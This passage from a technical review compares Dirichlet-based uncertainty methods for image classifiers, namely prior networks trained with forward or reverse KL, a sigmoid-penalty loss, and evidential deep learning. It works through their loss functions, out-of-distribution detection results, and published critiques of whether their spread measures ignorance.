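No Dirichlet has that shape, so the network can only approximate it. The forward divergence becomes very large wherever the target has density and the output has almost none, so the best fit must cover both corners. A Dirichlet can do that only with concentrations below one, which push its density to the corners and edges. Malinin and Gales call this inverting the Dirichlet, since the intended output was a sharp peak between the two classes.

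With three classes, an input may be equally likely to have either of the first two labels and never have the third. For $\beta = 100$, its targets are Dir(101,1,1) and Dir(1,101,1). Under the first target, the average log-probability is −0.02 for class one and −5.21 for each of the others. Averaging over the two labels gives −2.61, −2.61 and −5.21. The best fit is the only Dirichlet with those averages, approximately Dir(0.28,0.28,0.17). Its precision of 0.73 is lower than the flat Dirichlet's precision of 3, so by that measure the network's output is more uncertain for a common training input than for an outlier.

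The fitted Dirichlet also predicts the wrong class probabilities. Its mean assigns 23% probability to the impossible third class, because the forward loss matches average log probabilities rather than the mean. Cross-entropy matches the mean, which helps explain why Malinin and Gales needed it as an extra term to classify accurately.

### Reverse KL averages the parameters

In 2019, Malinin and Gales swapped the two distributions in the divergence. The average loss on the same ambiguous input becomes

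$$\sum_c p_c\, \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, D_c) = \mathbb{E}_q\Big[\ln q(\mu) - \sum_c p_c \ln D_c(\mu)\Big].$$

Now the logarithms of the target densities are averaged, which is equivalent to multiplying the densities together, each raised to the power $p_c$. The logarithm of a Dirichlet density is a constant plus $\sum_k (t_k - 1) \ln \mu_k$, where the $t_k$ are its concentrations. Averaging such expressions just averages the concentrations, so the combined target is again a Dirichlet:

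$$\bar{t}_k = \sum_c p_c\, t_k^{(c)} = 1 + \beta p_k.$$

In the three-class example, this gives Dir(51,51,1), a narrow peak midway between the first two classes. The network can output this distribution exactly.

The next table compares three possible outputs for this ambiguous input. The last two columns give the average loss over the two labels.

| Output | Precision | Predicted probabilities | Mutual information | Forward loss | Reverse loss |
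|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dir(51,51,1) | 103 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.01 | 0.009 | 193 | 67 |
| Dir(0.28,0.28,0.17) | 0.73 | 0.39, 0.39, 0.23 | 0.62 | 3.0 | 256 |
| Dir(1,1,1) | 3 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.265 | 6.6 | 141 |

The intended output is by far the worst of the three under the forward loss and the best under the reverse loss. The output with the lowest forward loss has more than twice the mutual information of the flat Dirichlet but a lower differential entropy (−4.3 compared with −0.69). If a network produced such outputs, differential entropy would detect outliers, but mutual information would rank them in the wrong order. Malinin and Gales found this pattern with noisy MNIST digits in 2018 but did not explain it.

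Malinin and Gales stress that minimising the forward divergence would be sensible if the correct Dirichlet were known for every input. The problem arises because each label supplies a target for only one corner of the simplex.

### How the reverse loss relates to cross-entropy

For a labelled image, the reverse divergence works out as

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha) \,\|\, \mathrm{Dir}(t^{(y)})\big) = \beta\,\big[\psi(\alpha_0) - \psi(\alpha_y)\big] - h(\alpha) + \text{const},$$

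where $h$ is the differential entropy. For large arguments, the digamma function is close to a logarithm, and the bracket is then close to $\ln(\alpha_0/\alpha_y)$, which is $-\ln p_y$. The reverse loss is therefore approximately $\beta$ times the ordinary cross-entropy, plus terms that pull the precision towards $\beta + K$. This is why it needs no separate cross-entropy term.

Reversing the divergence also changes the balance between labelled images and outliers. With three classes and $\beta = 100$, the forward loss is 6.6 for a flat output on a labelled image and 141 for the output Dir(101,1,1) on an outlier. Under the reverse loss, these two values are swapped. With equal weights, the forward loss therefore places much more emphasis on the outliers, which may have contributed to its poor accuracy. For SVHN, Malinin and Gales set $\gamma$ to 1 for the forward loss and 10 for the reverse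 loss, which is consistent with this change in balance.

### The precision as a discriminator

Outliers enter the average in the same way as labels do. Let $r(x)$ again be the probability that $x$ came from the labelled data's source and not from the outliers, with the outliers weighted by $\gamma$. The labelled targets then have a combined weight of $r(x)$ and the flat target has the rest. For an idealised network that can give any output at any input, the optimum under the reverse loss is

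$$\alpha_c(x) = 1 + \beta\, r(x)\, p(c|x), \qquad \alpha_0(x) = K + \beta\, r(x).$$

The precision depends only on how common the input is among the labelled data relative to the outliers, not on the class probabilities. A network trained with the confidence loss cannot separate the two, because its output mixes $r(x)$ with the classifier's certainty.

With 20 countries and $\beta = 100$, the common side of a euro coin gets a concentration of 6 for every country and a precision of 120. A poker chip gets a concentration of 1 for every country and a precision of 20. Both predictions are uniform, so only the precision distinguishes them. Precision also distinguishes a clearly labelled image in a region where outliers are equally common from an ambiguous image with no outliers nearby. With ten classes, the first has a precision of 60 and the second has a precision of 110.

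This is a stronger argument for the Dirichlet than the intended shapes alone, but it assumes a perfectly trained network, and real networks seem to fall short of that. When Nandy and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with the reverse loss, low precision predicted the classifier's mistakes with an AUROC of 88.7%. If precision depended only on familiarity, it should predict mistakes poorly, unless the misclassified images were also unusually similar to the outliers. Some may have been, because the outliers were CIFAR-100 images.

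### Accuracy and detection after the reversal

Malinin and Gales trained five networks with each loss, this time without adding cross-entropy to either. They again used CIFAR-100 as outliers for CIFAR-10 and scored the inputs by mutual information. The ensemble in the table combines the five plain networks.

| Method | CIFAR-10 error | AUROC, SVHN | AUROC, LSUN | AUROC, TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
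| Plain network | 8.0% | – | – | – |
| Ensemble of five plain networks | 6.6% | 89.5% | 93.2% | 90.3% |
| Forward KL | 14.7% | 97.8% | 91.6% | 92.4% |
| Reverse KL | 7.5% | 98.2% | 95.7% | 95.7% |

The forward loss nearly doubled the plain network's error, while the reverse loss reduced it slightly. The difference was smaller on SVHN, where the errors were 5.7% for the forward loss, 4.2% for the reverse loss and 4.3% for the plain network. Malinin and Gales report no forward results for CIFAR-100 (100 classes) or TinyImageNet (200 classes), and describe the forward loss as difficult to train on datasets with many classes. The reverse loss had errors of 28.1% on CIFAR-100 and 40.3% on TinyImageNet, compared with 30.4% and 41.7% for the plain network.

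The reverse loss improved detection by about 4 points on LSUN and 3 on TinyImageNet. The difference on SVHN was well within the variation between runs. The CIFAR-100 classifier trained with the reverse loss barely distinguished its test images from CIFAR-10 images.

Mutual information may have put the forward loss at a disadvantage, given how that loss treats ambiguous inputs. Nandy and colleagues repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10, and their results suggest that the choice of measure can matter a great deal. Their forward network separated CIFAR-10 from TinyImageNet with an AUROC of 93.7% by differential entropy, 92.8% by maximum probability and only 73.3% by mutual information. Their reverse network had an AUROC between 97.5% and 97.8% by all three measures. So the fault that Malinin and Gales identified on two-dimensional clusters can also appear on photographs. It does not always appear,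 since Malinin and Gales's own forward network from 2018, trained with the extra cross-entropy, had an AUROC of 94.3% by mutual information on the same datasets.

Reversing the loss also changes what differential entropy measures. On the overlapping clusters, Malinin and Gales found that differential entropy followed the class structure more closely after reverse training. They suggest that it measures total uncertainty after reverse training and unfamiliarity after forward training. Their earlier finding that differential entropy is the best detection score under heavy noise may therefore not hold for the better loss.

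Nandy and colleagues could not train a network on the reverse loss with stochastic gradient descent, the usual optimiser for such networks, and had to use Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight. They also found that a larger $\beta$ makes optimisation harder. Their reverse network misclassified 9.4% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 5.9% for their plain network. They trained the plain network with stochastic gradient descent, so the optimiser may account for some of the gap.

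### Why ambiguous inputs can still resemble outliers

Nandy and colleagues argue that the reverse loss only partly solves the original problem. The possible classes of an ambiguous input share the target concentration $\beta$. A Dirichlet is flatter when the classes share its precision than when one class has nearly all of it, so the output for an ambiguous input can resemble the output for an outlier.

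With three classes, the targets Dir(51,51,1) and Dir(1,1,1) are still easy to tell apart, but the difference shrinks as the number of classes grows. If 100 classes are all equally likely and $\beta = 100$, each class gets a concentration of 2, compared with 1 for an outlier.

Nandy and colleagues' account of confident inputs is less convincing. The reverse loss sets the target concentration of each wrong class to exactly 1, but they assume that it drives these concentrations far below 1, and their example of a confident output gives each of them only 0.01. With 100 classes, the concentrations of the wrong classes add up to 99, so the target for a clearly labelled image has a top probability of only 101/200, or about 50%. Its mutual information is 0.21, almost as high as the 0.23 for the completely ambiguous input. The top probability is 92% with ten classes and 34% with 200. So when there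 are many classes, a $\beta$ of 100 is too small even for unambiguous inputs.

A reviewer of Nandy and colleagues' paper also questioned the argument. The reviewer wrote that the equations show a tendency towards flatter outputs but do not imply that ambiguous inputs and outliers become indistinguishable. A better result with a new loss would not prove the diagnosis either, because the two losses differ in several ways. The reviewer later said that the reply had dealt with the main concerns.

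### A separate term for the precision

The third loss drops target Dirichlets altogether. Nandy and colleagues use ordinary cross-entropy for the mean and control the precision with an additional term. For labelled data and outliers, the losses are

$$L_{\text{in}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim P_{\text{in}}}\Big[-\log p_y(x) - \frac{\lambda_{\text{in}}}{K}\sum_{c=1}^K \sigma(z_c(x))\Big],$$

$$L_{\text{out}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P_{\text{out}}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^K \log p_c(x) - \frac{\lambda_{\text{out}}}{K}\sum_{c=1}^K \sigma(z_c(x))\Big],$$

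and the total is $L_{\text{in}} + \gamma L_{\text{out}}$. The sigmoid function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, rises from 0 to 1 as the logit increases. Without the sigmoid terms, this is the confidence loss.

Unlike cross-entropy, the sigmoid term depends on the overall level of the logits, so it can control the precision. A positive weight pushes the logits up and a negative weight pushes them down.

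If the loss used the precision itself, $\sum_c \exp(z_c)$, in place of the sigmoid, the network could keep lowering its loss by inflating the logits of labelled images, because the exponential has no upper limit, and cross-entropy would cease to matter. When Nandy and colleagues tried this, the training loss became numerically undefined. The sigmoid has a slope of 0.25 at a logit of 0 but only 0.007 at 5 or −5, so it has little effect on logits that far from zero. Concentrations are the exponentials of the logits, so logits of 5 and −5 correspond to concentrations of about 148 and 0.007.

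One of Nandy and colleagues' reviewers objected most strongly to this substitution, having plotted the two functions and found that the sigmoid approximates the precision badly. The reviewer initially recommended rejection but raised the score after the reply. The sigmoid is a poor approximation for large logits, but the method only needs a bounded function that increases with the logits. The objection does weaken the link to the Dirichlet, since the loss never calculates a divergence between Dirichlets or refers to one.

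### Why the outlier weight is negative

Suppose first that both weights are positive and $\lambda_{\text{in}}$ is larger. The network might then assign Dir(10,10,10) to an ambiguous in-distribution input and Dir(3,3,3) to an outlier. The outlier has higher mutual information, as it should, but the values are not very far apart (0.10 and 0.03).

A negative $\lambda_{\text{out}}$ pushes an outlier's logits below zero and its concentrations below one, while the uniform target keeps them roughly equal. This produces a Dirichlet such as Dir(0.1,0.1,0.1), whose density is highest along the edges and corners of the simplex. Its mutual information is 0.84, compared with 0.03 for Dir(10,10,10) and a theoretical maximum of 1.10 for three classes. Such an output means that one class almost certainly has nearly all the probability, but gives no indication of which one. This is an odd way to describe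 an unfamiliar image, since no class is correct, but it works as an outlier signal because an ambiguous familiar input should not produce it.

Under forward KL, ambiguous in-distribution inputs had concentrations below one and outliers had a flat Dirichlet. Nandy and colleagues reverse this fault by giving the concentrations below one to the outliers.

The reverse loss could in principle do the same with a target of 0.1 per class for outliers. Nandy and colleagues tried this with a CIFAR-100 classifier, and its AUROC on TinyImageNet fell from 83.8% to 80.4%. Although the loss is lowest when the output equals the target, the trained networks often produced a mix of concentrations above and below one for an outlier.

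In their main experiments, Nandy and colleagues set $\gamma = 0.5$, $\lambda_{\text{in}} = 0.5$ and $\lambda_{\text{out}} = 1/K - 0.5$, which is −0.4 for 10 classes and −0.49 for 100. They did not tune these settings on the OOD test sets. Much larger weights would reduce accuracy.

### Does the Dirichlet beat a uniform target?

The most important comparison is with Outlier Exposure, because it isolates what the Dirichlet adds. Outlier Exposure, from Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, uses the confidence loss with collected images as outliers. Nandy and colleagues gave both methods the same network architecture and the same outliers: CIFAR-100 for the CIFAR-10 classifier, CIFAR-10 for the CIFAR-100 classifier, and 25,000 random ImageNet photographs for the TinyImageNet classifier.

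The table gives AUROCs. Outlier Exposure does not use a Dirichlet distribution, so its score is the entropy of the prediction. For the loss with the sigmoid terms, the table gives results with both entropy and mutual information as the score.

| Known classes | OOD test set | Plain, entropy | Outlier Exposure, entropy | Reverse KL, mutual information | Sigmoid terms, entropy | Sigmoid terms, mutual information |
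|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 89.5% | 98.3% | 97.8% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 91.0% | 98.4% | 98.7% | 99.2% | 99.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 71.4% | 91.2% | 83.8% | 90.7% | 94.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 75.0% | 93.7% | 89.3% | 94.0% | 96.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Textures | 64.7% | 81.2% | 76.9% | 79.5% | 85.2% |
| TinyImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 79.2% | 92.6% | 82.8% | 99.8% | 99.9% |

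On CIFAR-10, the choice of loss hardly matters once training includes outliers. With 100 or 200 classes, the reverse KL network does clearly worse than Outlier Exposure. Nandy and colleagues emphasise maximum probability as the score for Outlier Exposure. With that score and the CIFAR-100 classifier, Outlier Exposure reaches 89.5% on TinyImageNet, still well above the 83.8% for reverse KL. A Dirichlet output alone is therefore no improvement. The growing deficit is consistent with the calculation that $\beta = 100$ is too small for many classes, although nobody tested a larger value in these experiments.

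The loss with the sigmoid terms beats Outlier Exposure. In the CIFAR-100 table, the two are about equal when scored by entropy, so the class probabilities are no better at detection. The advantage comes from scoring by mutual information, which adds 2 to 6 points. This gain is possible only because the level of the logits carries information that softmax discards. It is better evidence for using the precision on ordinary photographs than the 2018 experiments on CIFAR-10, where the different measures gave nearly the same results.

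The TinyImageNet classifier's results are harder to explain, because even entropy improved by 7 points over Outlier Exposure. Its outliers are also questionable, because TinyImageNet is a subset of ImageNet and a random sample of ImageNet photographs probably included some of the known classes.

An experiment by Nandy and colleagues suggests that the unusual Dirichlet shape for outliers is not the main source of the gain. They trained CIFAR-100 classifiers with one of the two sigmoid weights set to zero. The first row below is Outlier Exposure, scored by entropy, and the other rows are scored by mutual information.

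| $\lambda_{\text{in}}$ | $\lambda_{\text{out}}$ | AUROC, TinyImageNet | AUROC, LSUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 91.2% | 93.7% |
| 0 | −0.5 | 91.1% | 93.8% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 93.6% | 95.9% |
| 0.5 | −0.49 | 94.5% | 96.5% |

Most of the improvement comes from raising the logits on labelled images. Also lowering them on outliers adds less than a point, and doing only that gives no improvement. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a much wider gap between the scores of typical inputs and outliers may barely change it.

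Another reviewer of Nandy and colleagues' paper described the method as closer to Outlier Exposure with a penalty on the logits than to a Dirichlet model, which seems right. Nandy and colleagues also did not score the Outlier Exposure network by its precision, or equivalently its energy, although they could have computed it from the logits, so part of their method's advantage might come from the score and not the training. Energy had no advantage over the confidence loss in Bitterwolf and colleagues' comparison, but their outliers were far more varied, which may leave less room for precision to improve detection.

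Nandy and colleagues also trained a simple two-class discriminator on the labelled images and outliers. For CIFAR-10, its AUROC on TinyImageNet was 99.0%, the same as with their loss. For CIFAR-100, it was 84.8%, about 10 points lower than with their loss, and on textures it was 20 points lower. The discriminator did much better than their loss on one test set, STL-10, where the AUROCs for CIFAR-10 were 93.7% and 85.3%. But one reviewer pointed out that STL-10 and CIFAR-10 share many classes. If a detector rejects an STL-10 photograph of a bird, which is a class in both datasets, it is responding to the style of the photograph.

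### The cost in finding mistakes

Training on outliers can make a classifier's uncertainty less useful for finding its mistakes. The next table gives Nandy and colleagues' results for accuracy and for AUROC when maximum probability is used to detect misclassified test images.

| Known classes | Result | Plain | Outlier Exposure | Reverse KL | Sigmoid terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | 94.1% | 94.2% | 90.6% | 94.4% |
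| CIFAR-10 | Detecting mistakes | 93.3% | 92.0% | 89.6% | 92.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | Accuracy | 72.3% | 71.6% | 71.1% | 72.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Detecting mistakes | 86.8% | 86.9% | 79.3% | 86.4% |
| TinyImageNet | Accuracy | 62.5% | 59.8% | 60.5% | 59.4% |
| TinyImageNet | Detecting mistakes | 86.7% | 85.9% | 81.9% | 85.4% |

The sigmoid terms lower performance in detecting mistakes by about a point or less, and accuracy on TinyImageNet by 3 points. The reverse KL loss causes much larger reductions, up to 7.5 points on CIFAR-100. These figures apply when the user switches to maximum probability for detecting mistakes. With mutual information, the score that detects OOD inputs best, the third loss detects mistakes on CIFAR-100 with an AUROC of only 82.3%.

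The loss with sigmoid terms improved calibration, at least by a measure that includes OOD inputs. Nandy and colleagues mixed equal numbers of in-distribution and OOD images and counted every prediction on an OOD image as wrong. On CIFAR-100, the calibration error was 6.6% for the plain network, 3.8% for Outlier Exposure, 3.5% for the loss with sigmoid terms and 10.4% for reverse KL. Reverse KL's targets give even the top class a low probability when there are 100 classes, which could have contributed to its higher error, although all the networks had their temperature adjusted first.

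A Dirichlet network should also separate images that the classifier finds ambiguous from images that belong to no known class. To measure this separation, Nandy and colleagues plotted each image by its maximum probability and differential entropy, fitted Gaussians to the misclassified and the OOD images, and calculated the KL divergence between the two distributions. For CIFAR-100 against TinyImageNet, the divergence rose from 1.8 with the reverse loss to 44.5 with their own. For CIFAR-10, it rose only from 1.4 to 2.1.

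The number is this large partly because the differential entropy of the outliers becomes so extreme, and it does not measure how many images a user would sort correctly. One reviewer of Nandy and colleagues' paper noted that it gives no rule for deciding whether an uncertain image is likely to be misclassified or is OOD, and was disappointed that the method detected mistakes at best about as well as other methods. The area chair called the paper borderline, with three reviewers mildly in favour and one mildly against, and accepted it while asking for a better justification of the design.

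## Dirichlet networks trained without outliers

A prior network gives flat Dirichlets to unfamiliar inputs because its training set includes outliers with that target. Evidential deep learning, in the sense used here, trains without outliers. Ulmer and colleagues also apply the term to prior networks. In *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018) trained a network on labelled data alone and interpreted its concentration parameters as counts of evidence.

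### Evidence and vacuity

In place of softmax, the network uses a function such as ReLU, which turns negative values into zero. Each class then has a number $e_k \ge 0$, its evidence, and the concentration parameters are

$$\alpha_k = e_k + 1, \qquad \alpha_0 = K + \sum_{k=1}^{K} e_k.$$

Without any evidence, the output is the flat Dirichlet. Sensoy and colleagues take the interpretation from Dempster–Shafer theory, a generalisation of Bayesian probability in which some belief can stay unassigned instead of being divided among the classes. Class $k$ gets a belief of $e_k/\alpha_0$, and the unassigned remainder is

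$$u = \frac{K}{\alpha_0},$$

now usually called the vacuity. For example, if a ten-class network finds 40 units of evidence for one class and none for the others, it outputs Dir(41,1,…,1). The precision is 50, the belief in that class is 0.8 and the vacuity is 0.2.

Vacuity also depends on the number of classes. With total evidence of 20, it is 0.13 for three classes and 0.20 for five. This is harmless when every test input goes through one classifier with fixed classes. But if the familiar inputs are questions with three possible answers and the OOD inputs are questions with five, the OOD questions will look more uncertain even if the network assigns them the same total evidence. *Rethinking Vacuity for OOD Detection in Evidential Deep Learning* (McNamara, 2026) addresses this inflation of detection scores.

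### The squared-error loss

Let $m_k = \alpha_k/\alpha_0$ be the mean probability of class $k$, and let $y_k$ be 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The loss for one labelled image is

$$L = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[(y_k - m_k)^2 + \frac{m_k(1-m_k)}{\alpha_0+1}\right] + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{Dir}(\tilde\alpha)\,\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(1,\dots,1)\big).$$

The first term in the brackets is the squared error of the mean prediction, and the second is the variance of the Dirichlet. Their sum is the expected squared error of a class-probability vector drawn from the Dirichlet. With three classes and no evidence for the wrong ones, this part of the loss is 0.833 when the correct class has no evidence, 0.055 when it has 10 units and 0.0009 when it has 100.

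The vector $\tilde\alpha$ is the network's output with the correct class's concentration reset to 1. The KL term therefore penalises only evidence for wrong classes. Its weight $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 1 over the first ten passes through the training data, so that the network doesn't converge to flat outputs before it has learned to classify. Sensoy and colleagues also tried two losses based on logarithms, but these produced excessive belief and less stable results.

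They explain the KL term with an example from MNIST. A network may learn that a large circle is evidence for the digit 0, but some sixes contain the same circle. If such sixes are rare, reducing the evidence for 0 can raise the loss on the zeros more than it lowers it on the sixes, so some misleading evidence remains. They prefer the total evidence to shrink to zero for any image that the network cannot classify correctly.

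That preference works against separating ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones. For an idealised network with two classes and $\lambda = 1$, we can calculate which output minimises the average loss on a common training input whose label varies:

| Share of labels for class one | Best output | Vacuity |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Unlimited evidence for class one | Approaches 0 |
| 95% | About Dir(9,1) | 0.20 |
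| 50% | About Dir(1.12,1.12) | 0.89 |

An input with no evidence has a vacuity of 1, so the last row is almost indistinguishable from complete ignorance, even if the training set contains thousands of copies of that input. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) describes the same effect for a network that predicts the tosses of a fair coin. A flat output then means "knowing the prediction does not matter", and doesn't show whether the network has learned that the coin is fair.

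### Why unfamiliar inputs might get little evidence

The loss sets no target for kinds of input that are absent from the labelled data. The method relies on the expectation that unfamiliar images should contain fewer of the patterns that the network learned to use as evidence. Some unfamiliar images still contain these patterns. The letter O, for example, has a large circle like the digit 0, and the loss doesn't prevent the network from assigning it plenty of evidence for that digit.

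Sensoy and colleagues tested the method with LeNet, a small early image network. They trained one network on MNIST digits and tested it on letters from notMNIST. They trained another on five of the CIFAR-10 classes and tested it on the other five. On the OOD images, these networks' predictions had higher entropy than those of an ordinary network, Monte Carlo dropout, an ensemble and several Bayesian networks. Accuracy was 99.3% on MNIST, compared with 99.4% for the ordinary network, and 83% on the five CIFAR-10 classes, compared with 76%.

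These results are weaker evidence of OOD detection than they look. Sensoy and colleagues plotted the entropy of predictions on OOD images alone and gave no AUROC, so a network that made a uniform prediction for every image, familiar or not, would have had the best possible curve. They did show that accuracy on familiar images rises towards 100% as the detector rejects more high-vacuity predictions, so the network was not uncertain about everything, but this tests misclassification detection rather than OOD detection. To compare the methods fairly, they used the entropy of the mean prediction, which leaves vacuity itself largely untested on OOD images.

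### Labels don't show how wide the spread should be

Even on familiar inputs, it is unclear what the spread of such a Dirichlet measures. Bengs and colleagues begin their 2022 critique with how probabilities are learned. If we toss a coin many times, the share of heads approaches the coin's true probability of heads, because each toss lands heads with that probability. To learn a distribution over probabilities in the same way, we would need samples of probabilities, such as the true values for many different coins. But a single coin has only one true probability of heads, and an image likewise has only one vector of true class probabilities, so there is no true distribution over those vectors for the network to learn.

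A Dirichlet can still represent a belief about the true value, but then how wide it should be depends on how much data the network was trained on. A loss that compares one Dirichlet with one label does not account for the amount of data.

Suppose a network is trained to minimize the expected log loss of a probability drawn from its Dirichlet. Log loss is convex, so by Jensen's inequality the average loss over the Dirichlet is never lower than the loss at its mean. The network therefore does best by putting all its density on a single point, which expresses complete certainty about the probability, however little data it was trained on. Bengs and colleagues prove this for convex losses in general, including squared error.

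The usual remedy is to add $\lambda$ times the KL divergence from the flat Dirichlet to the loss, which penalizes narrow outputs. For the log loss, the best output can be calculated exactly. The table compares this output with the result of ordinary Bayesian updating, which starts from a flat Dirichlet and adds one to a concentration parameter for each toss.

| Data | Bayesian updating | Log loss alone | Log loss with $\lambda = 0.1$ |
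|---|---|---|---|
| 7 heads in 10 tosses | Dir(8,4) | All density at 0.7 | Dir(8,4) |
| 700 heads in 1,000 tosses | Dir(701,301) | All density at 0.7 | Dir(8,4) |

With ten tosses, the penalised loss happens to give the Bayesian answer. With a thousand tosses, the Bayesian standard deviation falls from 0.13 to 0.014, but the output of the penalised loss doesn't change. This is because the penalty applies to every training example and so grows with the data, leaving only the share of heads to affect the result.

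Setting $\lambda = 1/N$ for $N$ tosses would recover the Bayesian answer exactly. Bengs and colleagues consider making $\lambda$ shrink with the sample size but object that the uncertainty would again be controlled from outside. That objection seems weak for a coin, since $1/N$ follows from Bayes' rule. It is stronger for images, because each image usually occurs only once and it is unclear how many other training images should count as evidence about it.

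### An error in the proofs and an odd simulation

Bengs and colleagues also claimed two theorems about the penalised loss. They concluded that the output never narrows to the true probability, however much data there is, if $\lambda$ is too large, and that it is always a single point if $\lambda$ is too small. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, found that both proofs use 0 for the differential entropy of a single point, when the correct value is $-\infty$. With that value, a single point has an infinite penalty for any positive $\lambda$, so the theorem about small $\lambda$ fails. The conclusion about large $\lambda$ becomes stronger, because the output cannot narrow to a point for any positive $\lambda$.

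The simulation in the 2022 paper doesn't quite match the theory either. Bengs and colleagues used squared error and simulated between 10 and 100,000 tosses of coins with a heads probability of 0.5 or 0.05. They measured the entropy of the best distribution, which could range from 0 for a single point to 9.97 for a flat distribution. When $\lambda$ was 0 or 0.00001, the entropy was 0 at every sample size. When $\lambda$ was 10, the entropy for the fair coin fell from 9.96 after 10 tosses to 4.87 after 100,000.

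Under the loss as written, the number of tosses should make no difference once the share of heads has settled. In the simulation, however, the entropy depends closely on the ratio $N/\lambda$. It is 4.87 both for 1,000 tosses with $\lambda = 0.1$ and for 100,000 tosses with $\lambda = 10$, as expected if the penalty is applied once to the whole sample, like a Bayesian prior. The simulated problem therefore seems to have been milder than the one in training.

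### Whether some other loss could work

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, asked whether any loss could reward an honest report of the spread. Losses that reward honest reports of ordinary predictions, such as cross-entropy, are called strictly proper scoring rules.

Nothing similar works for distributions over probabilities. Someone who believes Dir(1,1) about a coin expects heads half the time, and so does someone who believes Dir(50,50). If the loss depends only on the reported distribution and one toss, any given report has the same expected loss for both people. The same report is therefore best for both, so no loss can make each of them do best by reporting their own belief. Two tosses of the same coin would help distinguish the two beliefs, because the first person expects the tosses to match 67% of the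 time and the second only 50.5%. But most image datasets have one label per image.

The paper's formal theorem makes a broader claim, which is too strong. According to the theorem, if a loss meets either of two sets of conditions, an honest report is not even among the best ones. The squared error of the mean prediction is a counterexample for two classes. It meets the first set of conditions, but an honest report is always among the best under it, along with every other distribution that has the same mean. The practical conclusion still holds, since such a loss gives no reason to prefer the honest spread. Bengs and colleagues suggest that learning at this level has to be Bayesian and start from a prior. Their paper contains no experiments.

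The result covers losses that compare a distribution with a label. Shen and colleagues point out that it can be avoided if a reasonable target distribution is available from another source, because a network can then learn that target by minimising a KL divergence.

### Comparing the spread with retrained networks

Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, propose one such target, which they call the reference distribution. For an input $x$, it is the distribution of predictions obtained by repeatedly drawing a new training set of the same size, training an ordinary network on it, and recording the network's prediction for $x$. It is wide where the prediction depends heavily on which examples are in the training set. It also depends on the architecture and the optimiser, so they don't present it as the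 only correct measure of ignorance.

Existing losses for Dirichlet networks fall into two groups. Some apply an ordinary loss to the mean of the Dirichlet. Dirichlets with different spreads can have the same mean, so these losses leave the spread undetermined, as in a softmax classifier. The others average the loss over the Dirichlet, and one of their minimisers is a Dirichlet concentrated at a single point.

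A penalty towards the flat distribution removes both problems, but Jürgens and colleagues argue that its weight $\lambda$ fixes the total uncertainty over the training data, which the network can only distribute. They prove that, for any data source, the learned distribution differs from the reference for some $\lambda$ and some input. This result is weak because a well-chosen $\lambda$ could still give a good match.

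In the experiment by Jürgens and colleagues, a small network estimated the probability of a binary label from one number $x$. The training values of $x$ lay between 0 and 0.5, and the true probability varied between 0.5 and 0.9. To approximate the reference distribution, they trained 100 ordinary networks on fresh samples. With the averaged loss and no penalty, the evidential network's 95% interval was extremely narrow, and its concentrations were still growing after 15,000 passes through the data. A penalty with $\lambda = 0.01$ widened the interval, but it still differed substantially from the reference, especially for $x$ above 0.5, where the network had no data. Other values of $\lambda$ up to 0.5 didn't help much.

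Jürgens and colleagues add that evidential methods may do well at OOD detection because it only requires scores that rank inputs correctly, even if the size of the scores is meaningless.

### The spread is a setting

Shen and colleagues go further and identify exactly what the penalised log loss trains a network to output. Multiplying the loss by $1/\lambda$ turns it into the reverse KL loss of a prior network with no outliers and a target concentration of $\beta = 1/\lambda$. The best output for an input with true class probabilities $p(c|x)$ is therefore

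$$\alpha_c(x) = 1 + \frac{p(c|x)}{\lambda}, \qquad \alpha_0 = K + \frac{1}{\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.01$, every familiar input should have a precision of $K + 100$, regardless of the size of the training set. Shen and colleagues trained several such networks on samples of increasing size. Test accuracy rose with sample size, but mutual information stayed almost constant.

The measure of data uncertainty also depends on $\lambda$, although it should reflect only the data. For a fair coin, the expected entropy of the best output is 0.65 at $\lambda = 0.1$ and 0.69 at $\lambda = 0.01$.

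Shen and colleagues extend the analysis to squared error, but they apply the penalty to the whole Dirichlet, whereas the 2018 loss first removes the evidence for the correct class. Their result therefore doesn't strictly cover the original method. The main conclusion still applies to that method, because the minimiser of an average loss per example doesn't depend on the number of examples.

Prior networks share this fault on familiar inputs. Malinin and Gales chose the target concentration by hand and said so, and their networks would be no more certain after seeing ten times as many labelled images. Training with outliers, however, makes the best precision under the reverse loss rise with $r(x)$, the probability that an input came from the labelled data and not from the outliers. This probability is a real property of the two data sources, and a network can learn it from examples. Without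 outliers, $r(x)$ is 1 wherever the loss applies, so the target precision is the same for every input. The critiques therefore undermine the claim that either kind of network measures its own ignorance, but there is still a sound reason to expect a prior network to detect inputs that resemble its outliers. Detection with an evidential network relies only on the expectation that precision will be lower far from the training data.

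### A detector all the same

Shen and colleagues conclude that these methods are best understood as energy-based detectors, which threshold the logarithm of the precision. Evidential training raises the precision on labelled data, but without outliers it doesn't lower the precision elsewhere. Detection then depends on how much the precision also rises on unfamiliar inputs.

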